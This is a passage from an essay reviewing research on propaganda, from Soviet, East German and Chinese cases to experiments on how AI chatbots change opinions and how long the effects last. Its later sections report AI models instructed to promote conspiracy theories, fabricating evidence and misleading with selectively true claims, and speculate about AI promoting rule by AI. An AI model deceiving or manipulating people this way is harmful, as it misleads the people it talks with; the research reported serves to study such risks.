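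Millar's own project questioned 2,793 people who had emigrated to the United States around 1980. Two thirds had been satisfied with their housing in the Soviet Union and 59 per cent with their medical care, but fewer than a quarter with the goods they could buy. In the Harvard interviews, the most successful people had complained least about Soviet society, but among these later emigrants, those with the best jobs, homes and incomes were the least satisfied. People under 31 were also less satisfied than those over 54 on all five subjects in the survey, although they had spent their whole lives under Soviet schooling and media. These emigrants were unusual too, since most had chosen to leave and a high proportion were Jewish and came from large cities. People could also be dissatisfied with living conditions and still believe in socialism.

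### Knowing the doctrine and believing it

From the 1960s, Soviet sociologists surveyed people inside the country, partly to find out whether the party's propaganda was working. Remington reviewed their published results in *Soviet Public Opinion and the Effectiveness of Party Ideological Work* (1983). In a large survey across three provinces, 85 per cent of people could name the basic advantages of socialism over capitalism, but nearly half couldn't satisfactorily answer questions about current foreign policy. Researchers also tested workers in Moscow and Tomsk before and after a year of political classes. Fewer than half knew the answers at the start. By the end, 70 per cent could pick out the right answers, but only 27 per cent could supply them unprompted.

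People can recite a doctrine without believing it. After the party had campaigned against religion for decades, a survey in Samarkand, in Soviet Central Asia, found that 95 per cent of those who held permanent voluntary posts in public life called themselves atheists, while most people who took no part in such work called themselves believers. Remington argues that the activists had stronger convictions mainly because they had earlier chosen to become activists, which had made them receptive to the party's messages. If so, the Soviet media mostly reinforced the views of a minority, much as the American media did in Erie County, even though the party controlled every newspaper.

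Some messages also contradicted what people saw at work. Propagandists told workers they were the masters of their society, but in one survey only a third thought they had even a moderate chance of influencing decisions in their own enterprise. In one city, sociologists added up everyone who supposedly held a voluntary public post and got a total larger than the city's population.

Remington also describes a case from communist Poland in which the same kind of newspaper article had opposite effects, depending on what readers already thought of the person in it. A Cracow newspaper praised a leading worker at each of two factories. At one, nearly everyone thought the paper had chosen well, and 82 per cent of the workforce treated their colleague better afterwards. At the other, 40 per cent thought it should have chosen someone else, and 56 per cent treated the worker worse.

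The Soviet surveys have serious weaknesses. Hardly any covered the whole country, and many questions offered only politically acceptable answers. Surveys that asked people where they got their news never listed Western radio as an option. Radio Liberty, an American-backed station, estimated that a fifth to a third of city dwellers listened to foreign broadcasts, so the party's monopoly was never complete. Since most of the surveys' faults would make propaganda look more successful than it was, the failures they recorded are more credible than the 85 per cent figure.

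The political scientist Stephen White was similarly sceptical. His articles of 1977 and 1980 questioned how effective Soviet propaganda and political education were, according to Hutcheson's memoir *Stephen White* (2026). In a 1979 book, White argued that other scholars had wrongly treated Soviet society as a direct result of Marxist-Leninist teaching, when much of it continued an older Russian political culture. If he was right, even the party's apparent successes may have only reinforced attitudes that people held before 1917. This is hard to test with the Soviet Union alone, because we can't observe how Russian attitudes would have developed without the Communist Party.

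### Public ritual in the last Soviet decades

Soviet elections had a single slate of candidates, chosen in advance, and Hutcheson notes that official turnout was well over 99 per cent. The anthropologist Alexei Yurchak studied how people experienced such rituals in *Everything Was Forever, Until It Was No More* (2005), and argued that by the 1970s official language had become so fixed that performing it correctly mattered more than what it meant. Members of the party's youth organisation raised their hands for resolutions they had barely listened to and then got on with things they cared about.

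Yurchak's account differs from Wedeen's account of Syria, in which people acted "as if" they revered their leader, because Yurchak objected to dividing people into a public mask and a true private self. Many of those who ignored the Soviet speeches sincerely valued equality, education and other ideals that the speeches praised. Most of them also assumed the system would last, yet they adapted quickly when it collapsed. His evidence comes largely from educated city dwellers, and some of it from memories collected after the collapse, when people may have recalled more detachment than they had felt.

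If Yurchak is right, counting believers misses an important effect of the rituals. They kept people cooperating with the state in a punctual, orderly way after those people had stopped listening to it, but gave them little reason to defend it.

### West German television in East Germany

The Soviet evidence doesn't let us separate the effect of the media from the effects of everything else in Soviet life. East Germany's geography allows a better comparison. By the 1980s, 85 to 90 per cent of East Germans regularly watched West German television, which was in their own language and often covered East German politics. Many scholars believed these broadcasts had undermined the communist regime.

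Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, tested this using the district of Dresden, where terrain and distance from the transmitters kept most people from receiving West German television. They used an East German survey of 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, from the winter before the Berlin Wall fell in November 1989. In the Dresden district, 64 per cent never watched West German television, compared with 2 per cent in seven other districts.

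People who watched were about as supportive of the regime as people who didn't. But those who disliked the regime may have been keener to watch, which would hide any effect in the other direction. Kern and Hainmueller therefore compared places instead of viewers:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\bar{y}_{\text{elsewhere}} - \bar{y}_{\text{Dresden}}}{p_{\text{elsewhere}} - p_{\text{Dresden}}}$$

Here *ȳ* is average support for the regime and *p* is the share of people who watched. The difference in viewing was about 0.62, so dividing by it makes the gap in support between places about 1.6 times as large. The result estimates the effect on people who would watch if they could get a signal and wouldn't otherwise. The estimate is valid only if living in Dresden affected political views only through television. To support this assumption, the researchers showed that the district resembled the others in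 housing, health care, consumer spending and jobs, and had voted much like them in 1946.

Western television made East Germans more supportive of the communist regime. It raised agreement with statements such as "I feel closely attached to East Germany" by about a fifth to a quarter of a point on a four-point scale, after adjustment for age, sex and parents' occupations.

The most likely reason is that people watched for entertainment. Viewing raised satisfaction with leisure by 0.4 points on a five-point scale. It may also have made West Germany look less attractive by showing crime and unemployment there, but that effect was smaller and could have been due to chance. Applications to emigrate also fit this explanation. Between 1985 and 1988, residents of counties in the Dresden district without Western television applied at more than twice the rate of those in counties with at least some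 reception, though the comparison covered only 16 counties. Officials in the town of Weissenberg, where residents had put up an illegal satellite dish, reported that people had become "much more content" and had withdrawn every application to leave. But the officials were pleading to keep the dish, so they had a reason to exaggerate.

The Western news programmes may still have cost the regime some support, since the estimate combines the effects of news and entertainment. But overall the regime gained support from broadcasts it had spent years trying to keep out. An AI companion that people enjoyed talking to might similarly make them more tolerant of whoever was in charge, even if it never mentioned politics.

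In the same survey, nearly two thirds of respondents said they were convinced of the Marxist-Leninist worldview, on unmarked questionnaires that they dropped into a sealed urn. The Wall fell within a year. Some respondents may have been hiding their views, as in Kuran's theory, but others may have meant what they said and still done nothing to save the regime.

### New textbooks in China

The best evidence that a state can change minds comes from Chinese high schools. Between 2004 and 2010, the government introduced new politics textbooks with the stated aim of shaping pupils' beliefs. The books presented the state as bound by law, distinguished "orderly" political participation under the party's leadership from the disorderly kind, and warned that markets left alone cause chaos and inequality.

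Provinces adopted the books in different years, and each switched completely for pupils entering high school that year. Pupils one year ahead of them kept the old books. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, used this to compare the views of nearly 2,000 students at Peking University, who had entered high school between 2006 and 2009. Their basic model was

$$y_{icp} = \gamma_c + \delta_p + \beta N_{cp} + \varepsilon_{icp}$$

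where *y* is the answer of student *i*, who started high school in year *c* in province *p*. The term *γ* covers whatever students who started in the same year have in common, and *δ* whatever students from the same province have in common. *N* is 1 for students who had the new books and 0 for the rest, and *ε* is individual variation. The effect of the books is *β*. Suppose that trust in officials rises by five points from one year's students to the next in a province that switches, and by one point in a province that doesn't. The books then get credit for the other four points.

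Students who had used the new books trusted officials more and thought bribery less common. They considered China more democratic, but were warier of free markets and of democracy without limits. They were also less likely to have invested in stocks or bonds. These differences all matched what the government wanted or what the books taught.

Other lessons in the books failed to persuade students. The books had no statistically significant effect on national identity or on attitudes towards ethnic minorities. If anything, views on protecting the environment moved away from the government's position, perhaps because students saw a conflict with economic growth. The books also did not clearly change political activity such as voting, though students had few opportunities for it.

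The students' answers don't look memorised for an exam, and Cantoni and colleagues avoided questions that resembled exam questions. When students rated their trust in local government from 1 to 5, the most common answer was 3 with either set of books. With the new books, fewer students chose 1, 2 or 3, and the share choosing 4 rose by nearly 12 percentage points. Even so, 65 per cent of all students gave local government a 3 or lower. Fear doesn't appear to explain the more favourable answers either, since the effect was no larger among cautious students than among those more willing to take risks.

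The sample was narrow. Only 18.6 per cent of the university's undergraduates responded, and students at China's leading university may react to textbooks differently from other young people. They were also at most a few years out of school. But the Communist Party had approved the old textbooks too, so the study compares two official accounts and can't show how differently the students would have thought if the party had never taught them politics.

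### Television and votes in Russia and Ukraine

Television can change adults' votes as well. In Russia's parliamentary election of 1999, only one national channel was independent of the government, and about a quarter of the population couldn't receive it. Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011), in *Media and Political Persuasion*, compared areas with and without the channel, and estimated that it reduced the vote for the government's party by 8.9 percentage points. The party was only a few months old, so few voters can have had a settled loyalty to it.

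Ukrainians had much firmer loyalties in 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea and war began in the east. Russian television, which openly took Russia's side, reached only some parts of Ukraine. In *Electoral Effects of Biased Media*, Peisakhin and Rozenas (2018) combined detailed local election results with their own survey. They found that the broadcasts substantially increased the vote for pro-Russian parties and candidates in the 2014 presidential and parliamentary elections. The broadcasts seemed to change how people voted rather than raise turnout among Russia's sympathisers.

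The effect depended heavily on what viewers already thought. In *When does Russian propaganda work — and when does it backfire*, Peisakhin and Rozenas explain that the broadcasts moved viewers inclined to believe Russian television towards Russia and pushed those inclined to disbelieve it away, leaving both sides more extreme.

This doesn't contradict the finding that the broadcasts changed votes. A person could feel close to Russia and still be unsure which party to support, especially after the upheavals of that year. Persuading such a person changes a vote, so it is more than reinforcement, but it is less than converting an opponent. It resembles the "activation" that Lazarsfeld's team saw among undecided voters in Erie County. An average also obscures the broadcasts' negative effect on people opposed to Russia. The campaign could be called a success if the aim was a larger pro-Russian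 vote, but it made it harder to get the whole country to accept Russian influence.

### Where "propaganda only reinforces" is too strong

The claim that propaganda only reinforces existing views is false as a general rule. The Chinese textbooks moved students away from distrust and also strengthened the trust of those who already had some. Students from the same provinces who used the older books are a fair guide to what these students would otherwise have thought. The claim is also too strong for adults choosing between new or unfamiliar parties, as in Russia in 1999. It is much more accurate for people who have already taken sides, such as Ukrainians who distrusted Russia or believers in Samarkand.

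The pupils' youth could explain the Chinese result, and evidence from German schooling under the Nazis supports this. Compulsory study could also explain it, since pupils have to study a textbook for years and pass exams on it, while adults can switch off a broadcast. None of these studies compared children and adults who received the same message in the same way, so they can't show how much of the effect is due to age and how much to compulsory study.

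Having no rival source helps a government, but it isn't essential. The Chinese students could read other accounts online, but the new books still changed their views. In East Germany the rival source was popular and often critical, yet it helped the regime. A rival source seems to harm a government most when people pay attention to the source's political case and can act on it, for instance by voting for someone else, as Russians could in 1999.

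It may matter more whether people can check a claim against their own experience. Soviet peasants knew what a collective farm was like, and workers knew whether anyone consulted them. Chinese students of 19 or 20 had probably dealt little with courts or with officials who wanted bribes, so a textbook could tell them something new about both. Mercier's account of plausibility checking would predict this difference, but none of these researchers set out to test his account, and it doesn't explain every result in China.

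Most people know about as little about government by AI as those students knew about the courts. They can't check propaganda about it against their own experience, so the failures of Soviet propaganda give only limited reason for confidence that they would reject it. That could change once AI systems run services people depend on, because people could then judge the results for themselves, as the peasants judged the collective farms.

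## What makes AI dialogue persuasive: tailoring, volume of claims or truth

Soviet newspapers and Nazi radio gave everyone the same message, whereas AI can tailor a message to a person's age, politics or personality. Experiments suggest that this tailoring adds little persuasive power on average, although much of the fear of AI propaganda concerns it. AI seems to change opinions mainly by making many claims, some of them false, so keeping personal data private may not be a good defence.

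### Tailoring to a profile

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of tailoring. The simplest was to give the AI the participant's initial score on the issue and a written explanation of it. The second was to train models on past conversations, about half of which came with this information and nine other facts about the participant, including age, education and party. The third used a "reward model", a separate AI model trained to predict which reply would change the participant's mind most. It chose among at least 12 possible replies at each turn, with or without the participant's details. On average, tailoring added 0.43 points on the 100-point scale, and no method added more than one point.

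*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. In two experiments with about 3,700 Americans, the AI argued against each participant's view of immigration or of teachers' politics in the classroom. Some participants read a generic message, and others read one written for someone with their characteristics. The rest had a six-turn conversation with an AI that either argued directly or used motivational interviewing, which meant asking participants about their own reasons for changing their minds.

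Most versions moved opinions by about 2.5 to 4 points. Neither the tailored message nor the conversations did better than the generic message. These experiments could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 points or more, so they could easily have missed a benefit as small as 0.43 points.

A smaller experiment found a much larger benefit from tailoring. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. With these facts, GPT-4 had 81 per cent higher odds than an uninformed human of bringing the participant closer to its side, which means it did better about 64 per cent of the time when the two were not equally persuasive. Without the facts,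 its odds were 22 per cent higher than a human's, a difference that could have been due to chance. Human debaters did no better with the facts.

The difference between tailored and untailored GPT-4 was only just statistically significant (P = 0.04), based on about 150 debates of each kind. The format was also unusual because the researchers assigned each participant a side to argue, regardless of their own view. In every condition except tailored GPT-4, participants tended to become more convinced of their assigned side. Tailoring may therefore have worked partly by counteracting people's tendency to persuade themselves.

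GPT-4 was also limited to one or two sentences at each stage, so it had to choose the right argument. Salvi and colleagues suspect that the facts about its opponent helped it do this, because its writing style was much the same with and without them.

People's ratings of messages also provide evidence for tailoring. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write adverts and political speeches for people with particular personalities or moral values. Extraverts preferred an iPhone advert written for extraverts, and people who cared more about fairness rated a climate speech about fairness higher. Tailoring to agreeableness had no clear effect, nor did tailoring exercise messages to whether people focus on achieving good outcomes or preventing bad ones.

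*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* similarly reports that people rated real political adverts as more persuasive when the adverts suited their personality. But people can rate an advert as persuasive without changing their minds. In one of Matz and colleagues' experiments, participants one standard deviation more extraverted would pay $33 more for the iPhone in the extraverted advert. When each participant saw only one version of the advert, matching it to their personality no longer significantly affected what they would pay.

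The experiments that measured opinions directly are better evidence, and the largest of them found little benefit from tailoring. But none tested an AI that knew a person well. An assistant could learn far more about someone from years of private conversations than researchers can from a short questionnaire, and Argyle and colleagues acknowledge that tailoring might be more effective with information that is harder to obtain.

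### Answering what a person has just said

An AI can also adapt to someone without having a profile of them, by replying to the objection they have just typed. Mercier thought Peter Singer would have this advantage if he could talk to each of his readers. The figure of 0.43 points measures only what a profile adds to this advantage, because the AI could read participants' messages in the untailored conversations too.

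Studies disagree on whether an AI persuades more in conversation than in a single message. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues measured a gain of roughly 3 points from conversation. Argyle and colleagues found no sign of a gain, although their study could have detected one of that size. Their conversations lasted a few minutes at most, compared with an average of nine in the 2025 experiments, and the AI made much the same main arguments in conversation as in the single messages. If conversation helps mainly by giving the AI time to say more, a short conversation that covers the same arguments should add little.

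AI seems to persuade poorly when it spends the conversation listening. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told some models to draw out participants' views before arguing, as in deep canvassing. These models, and others that appealed to participants' moral values, persuaded less than models told only to be as persuasive as they could. In Argyle and colleagues' experiments, motivational interviewing, in which the AI offered no arguments of its own, often had the weakest effect.

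Human persuaders may be different. In the 2026 contest between AI and human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues asked the humans what they had relied on. Conversations that relied on stories, shared values or open questions were no more persuasive than those that relied on facts, but the researchers don't report that they were less persuasive.

### The number of claims

The most persuasive strategy in the 2025 experiments was to concentrate on facts and evidence. Models with this instruction moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. They also made more fact-checkable claims. The number of such claims in a conversation is its claim density. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion.

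In the 2026 contest, elite debaters wrote 54 words per reply on average and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. For a more direct test, Hackenburg and colleagues made some AI models write messages of human length and wait about 92 seconds before replying. The average number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the AI's four-point lead over coached debaters disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 points, 95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

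Participants talked with the slower AI for as many turns as before, so shorter conversations don't explain the result. Their ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100. Ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and felt understood fell only about half as much.

Slowing the AI down reduced its words and its speed as well as its claims, so this comparison alone can't show which of them mattered. Hackenburg and colleagues also compared 13 groups of human and AI conversations, using a line of the form

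$$E = a + b\log c$$

Here *E* is a group's average persuasive effect, *c* is its average number of checkable claims, and *a* and *b* are constants estimated from the data. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of the number of claims is associated with the same increase in persuasion, so the thirtieth claim is associated with a smaller increase than the third.

The line accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect between the groups (R² = 0.89), and it fitted about equally well for humans and AI models. When the researchers analysed claims and words together, claims were more strongly associated with persuasion than words were. After they accounted for the number of claims, whether the persuader was a human or an AI made no clear difference.

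This high R² describes 13 group averages, so it doesn't mean that the number of claims predicts how much any one person's views will change. The groups also differed in other ways that might affect persuasion.

The same results allow a rough check of whether the number of claims explains persuasiveness. The full-speed AI made 37 claims to the slowed AI's 12, about 1.6 doublings, and was 4.2 points more persuasive, or about 2.6 points per doubling. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54 per cent. At the same rate per doubling, this should have made them about 1.6 points more persuasive. The measured gain was 1.0 point, with a margin of error that included both 1.6 and zero.

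But those figures also imply that the coached debaters made fewer than five claims per conversation, and they still matched an AI that made 12. Their claims must have been more persuasive on average, perhaps because the debaters chose them better. The number of claims may explain most of the AI's lead without being the only thing that makes a conversation persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why more claims persuade more, and their data can't distinguish between them. Each claim may add a little to the case. A longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters most to the person hearing it. Or people may treat many arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing each one. The AI's speed might also leave people less time to think of objections.

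If a long list helps people find the argument that suits them, an AI that can make 37 claims depends less on choosing the right one in advance. This would explain why a profile added so little in the 2025 conversations but seemed to help GPT-4 when it could write only a sentence or two at a time. Argyle and colleagues' results fit this explanation less well, because they found no clear benefit from tailoring even a single message.

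Mercier thinks people are good at telling strong arguments from weak ones. If people responded to the sheer number of arguments, that would be a bigger problem for his view, because an AI could then persuade them with many poor ones.

### Whether false claims persuade less

In the 2026 contest, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. If people could check claims as they heard them, the false ones should have persuaded less. The line fit less well when only accurate claims were counted, with an R² of 0.75. Participants also rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up". These ratings had a correlation of 0.05 with the actual share of inaccurate claims, so participants could hardly tell how inaccurate their partner had been.

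Making an AI more persuasive can make it less accurate. In the 2025 experiments, using a reward model to choose the replies of open-source models raised their persuasive effect by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts lowered its share of accurate claims much more, from 78 to 62 per cent. In the conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues expected to be most persuasive, about 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 per cent.

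The false claims may have been a by-product of making more claims. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use real facts. But the instruction raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether false claims make a model more persuasive.

Experiments on conspiracy theories provide a better test, because researchers can randomly assign an AI to argue for the true side or the false one. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers accepted only those who answered between 25 and 75. In the first three experiments, a fact-checking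 AI classified 91 per cent of the theories as false.

The AI then argued either for or against the theory. The instructions allowed it to invent evidence in every experiment except the third. The table shows how many points belief moved in the direction the AI was arguing.

| AI model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
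| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be truthful | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

When the AI was free to lie, the true side had no consistent advantage. One participant began with a confidence of 49 in the theory that the government sprays "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour. This rose to 99 after standard GPT-4o agreed with the theory and fabricated evidence for it.

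These results don't refute Mercier's account of plausibility checking, because most people know too little about aircraft trails to notice a contradiction, just as Kubsch's student knew too little physics. Knowledge should then offer some protection, but in the 2026 contest the AI's lead over humans was only slightly smaller among better-informed participants (5.4 points) than among less-informed ones (7.0 points).

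The true side did have an advantage in two other respects. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against their theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for it. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. When the AI argued against the theory, the share of participants who would publicly support it fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude or Grok argued for it, that share rose by less than 9 points, which could have been due to chance.

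Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. This fits Mercier's view that people check claims more carefully when they have something to lose by being wrong, but voters in a secret ballot don't risk their reputation.

### What a truth-only instruction changes

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two thirds and barely affected its ability to argue against them. The drop was partly because the AI didn't argue for the theory in about 15 per cent of conversations, despite being asked to, and often argued against it as it set out the facts. These conversations lowered belief by 14 points on average.

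When GPT-4o did argue for the theory truthfully, it still had 64 per cent of the effect it had without the instruction to be truthful. So truth had some advantage with listeners, but much of the protection came from the AI's behaviour. The third experiment was not preregistered, meaning the researchers had not publicly committed to its analysis beforehand. But GPT-5.2, a newer OpenAI model tested in the fourth experiment, behaved similarly without being told to be truthful. It usually argued against theories it was supposed to promote, and belief in them fell by 14 points.

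A persuader can mislead people with true claims by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context, a practice called paltering. Costello and colleagues found that belief in the theories still rose by 11.5 points in the quarter of standard GPT-4o's conversations with the most accurate claims. Claude raised belief at least as much as Gemini did, though the share of its claims that were false was less than half of Gemini's. Someone promoting rule by AI might therefore have little need to lie. An AI could list real cases of official corruption and real successes of automated services without mentioning the honest officials or the systems that failed. Checking each claim separately would not reveal these omissions.

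Corrections worked well in these experiments. After the AI had argued for a theory, participants read that it might have used false information, then talked with a fresh copy of GPT-4o that went through its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points and ended about 6 points below its starting level. The participant who had reached 99 on chemtrails finished at 10. The new beliefs were clearly not yet hard to change, but the correction came within minutes from an AI that could read the whole earlier conversation, and a propagandist would not arrange for that.

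### When nobody tells the AI to persuade

In all of these conversations, researchers had told the AI to take a side. People who ask a chatbot about politics usually want information or discussion, and the effects may then be more benign. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) tested this in *DeliberationBench* by comparing AI conversations with deliberative polls, which are meant to show what the public would think if it had time to consider an issue properly. The organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens discuss the issue in small groups, question experts who disagree, and then answer the same survey again.

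Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects including taxes, voting and energy. They recruited 4,088 Americans and had most of them discuss one group of proposals with one of six AI models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4. The researchers did not instruct the models to persuade. The remaining participants talked with the AI about travel.

About 44 per cent of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. Average opinion tended to move in the same direction as it had in the deliberative polls, and the six models had very similar effects. Opinions in the travel group didn't follow this pattern, so talking to an AI doesn't by itself explain the result.

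This is some evidence that ordinary AI conversations can inform people. But it is indirect, because two processes can push opinion the same way for different reasons, and the researchers didn't check the AI's claims for accuracy. The choice of experts and the briefing materials may also have biased the polls.

Deliberation in the polls had brought people's opinions closer together and narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. After the AI conversations, by contrast, opinions were slightly more spread out than before, though not significantly more so than in the travel group, and the gap between the parties had hardly changed. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that AI models may be more inclined than political opponents to tell people what they want to hear, but they didn't test this explanation.

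More than half of the 65 proposals were about how chatbots should behave, such as how human-like they should be. Opinions on these also moved in the same direction as in the polls, so people who ask an AI about AI policy don't necessarily get a self-serving answer. But the experiment tested six models as their developers had released them, and a developer could later instruct a model to favour the company's interests. Hewitt and colleagues suggest paying particular attention to cases where a model's influence differs from a poll's in a way that benefits the model's developer. This check requires a recent poll on the same question, and public attitudes to AI are changing so quickly that even a 2023 poll may soon be out of date.

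## How long the effects last

Most of the AI experiments described so far measured opinions within minutes of the conversation. A change that disappears within a week could still decide a vote held the next day, but it wouldn't make a population accept a form of government for years. Fading also limited older kinds of persuasion. AI would remove that limit only if its effects faded more slowly or if it could keep renewing them.

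### Adverts and doorstep conversations

In early 2006, Rick Perry's re-election campaign for governor of Texas let a team led by the political scientist Alan Gerber experiment with about $2 million of television and radio advertising. The team randomly chose when the television adverts would start in different parts of the state and how many would run. Interviewers phoned about 1,000 voters a day to track the results, which the team published in 2011. The adverts clearly raised support for Perry while they were on air, but most of the gain disappeared within a week or two. The team concluded that the adverts had probably brought favourable thoughts about Perry to mind for a while, without adding much to voters' lasting judgement of him.

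Conversation can have longer-lasting effects. In 2016, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla published an experiment on deep canvassing, in which canvassers ask people about their own experiences and listen without judging them. Canvassers in Florida talked with voters for about ten minutes about transgender people. They asked voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, and to consider whether transgender people might feel the same way. A control group talked about recycling. Three months later, voters who had discussed transgender people still viewed them more favourably than the control group did. They were also more supportive of a law against discrimination, even after seeing opposing arguments.

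The effects of a conversation do not always last. Kalla and Broockman's review of election campaigns found that the effects of early contact with voters faded before election day. In a separate study, Santoro and Broockman had Democrats and Republicans talk to each other, and the benefits of a single conversation had faded by a follow-up three months later.

The effects of deep canvassing may have lasted because voters did much of the persuading themselves. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) set out to test the theory that people hold on longer to arguments they have worked out themselves than to arguments they have been given. If the theory is right, the method that changes minds most at first may not be the one whose effects last for months. Deep canvassing worked comparatively poorly for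 AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, but that comparison covered only opinions straight after the conversation.

### AI's effects after a week and a month

The AI effect that faded fastest was on feelings towards political opponents. Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, had 1,104 Democrats chat with an AI for five minutes. For about half, the AI played a typical Republican and answered questions about environmental policy, and with the others it debated whether cats or dogs are better. Right after the chat, people who had talked with the "Republican" rated their feelings towards Republicans 9.8 points warmer on a 100-point scale than the others did. A week later the difference was 1.0 point, which could have been due to chance.

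Many participants rated Republicans at or near zero, so a difference in averages may describe the effect poorly. When Lira Luttges and colleagues compared participants' ranks instead of their scores, about a fifth of the effect remained after a week. They also found a small effect when they combined these results with a follow-up of an earlier experiment. This effect seemed strongest among the most extreme partisans, but the planned test for such a difference was not significant.

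Changes in opinions about policy have lasted better. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect in Lin and colleagues' election experiment also remained after a month.

That experiment had moved Americans' preference between Harris and Trump by 2 to 3 points on average, so roughly one point was left. An advert may have an effect of about that size on the day someone sees it. In Coppock and colleagues' experiments, adverts moved ratings of candidates by 0.05 points on a scale from 1 to 5, which is equivalent to about 1.3 points on a 100-point scale. The two studies asked different questions, so the comparison is approximate.

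### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In one much-cited experiment, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), the effect of talking to an AI faded almost not at all. Many psychologists have argued that people believe conspiracy theories because the theories meet emotional needs, such as the need for certainty or control, in which case evidence shouldn't change their minds. The paper proposed that earlier attempts to change them had failed because believers in the same theory often rely on different evidence, which a standard rebuttal doesn't address.

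Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and explained why. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, summarised the theory in a short statement, and the participant rated their belief in that statement from 0 to 100. Costello and colleagues excluded anyone who answered below 50. They randomly assigned 60 per cent of the rest to discuss the theory with the AI and 40 per cent to discuss a neutral topic with it. For the discussions of conspiracy theories, they gave the AI the participant's rating and reasons and instructed it to argue against the theory. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI. The conversations had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average.

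In the first of two experiments, belief fell 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than in the control group. About 27 per cent of them ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. The difference was 12.3 points in the second experiment, which changed how participants were asked about conspiracy theories.

The conversations also weakened beliefs that people might have been expected to defend. Belief that fraud had decided the 2020 US presidential election fell by about 11 points. Among people who rated their conspiracy theory as extremely important to their view of the world, belief fell by 5.8 points, though the margin of error ran from 0.3 to 11.4. People also became slightly more sceptical of conspiracy theories they hadn't discussed.

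Costello and colleagues surveyed participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change in belief at either point. The estimated average change over the two months was 0.03 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2.3 points in each direction. About 14 per cent of participants didn't complete the follow-up. Even if all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect would have been 12.7 points.

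In 2026, the journal *Science* warned readers about errors in the 2024 article it had published on using AI chatbots to debunk conspiracy theories. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the researchers had applied their rules for excluding participants inconsistently, and that a programming error had added extra rows to the public data. The researchers told the journal that a corrected analysis gave results of similar size. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students had reproduced the paper's results in two independent experiments.

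In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data covering 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. The description of these data still reports that belief fell by about 20 per cent and that the effect remained two months later. The detailed figures above come from the original analysis, so the corrected values may differ slightly, but the errors don't seem to explain why the effect didn't fade.

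Other studies suggest that such effects can last. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment after the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in 2024, which some Democrats thought had been faked and some Republicans thought was an inside job. An AI reduced these beliefs more than a fact sheet did. Two months later, after a second attempt on Trump's life, people who had talked with the AI about the first were half as likely as others to believe conspiracy theories about the second. The earlier conversation couldn't have given them facts about the second attempt, so they had perhaps learned to be more cautious. ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* reports lasting reductions in belief, along with more favourable views of Jews.

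### Five to ten months later

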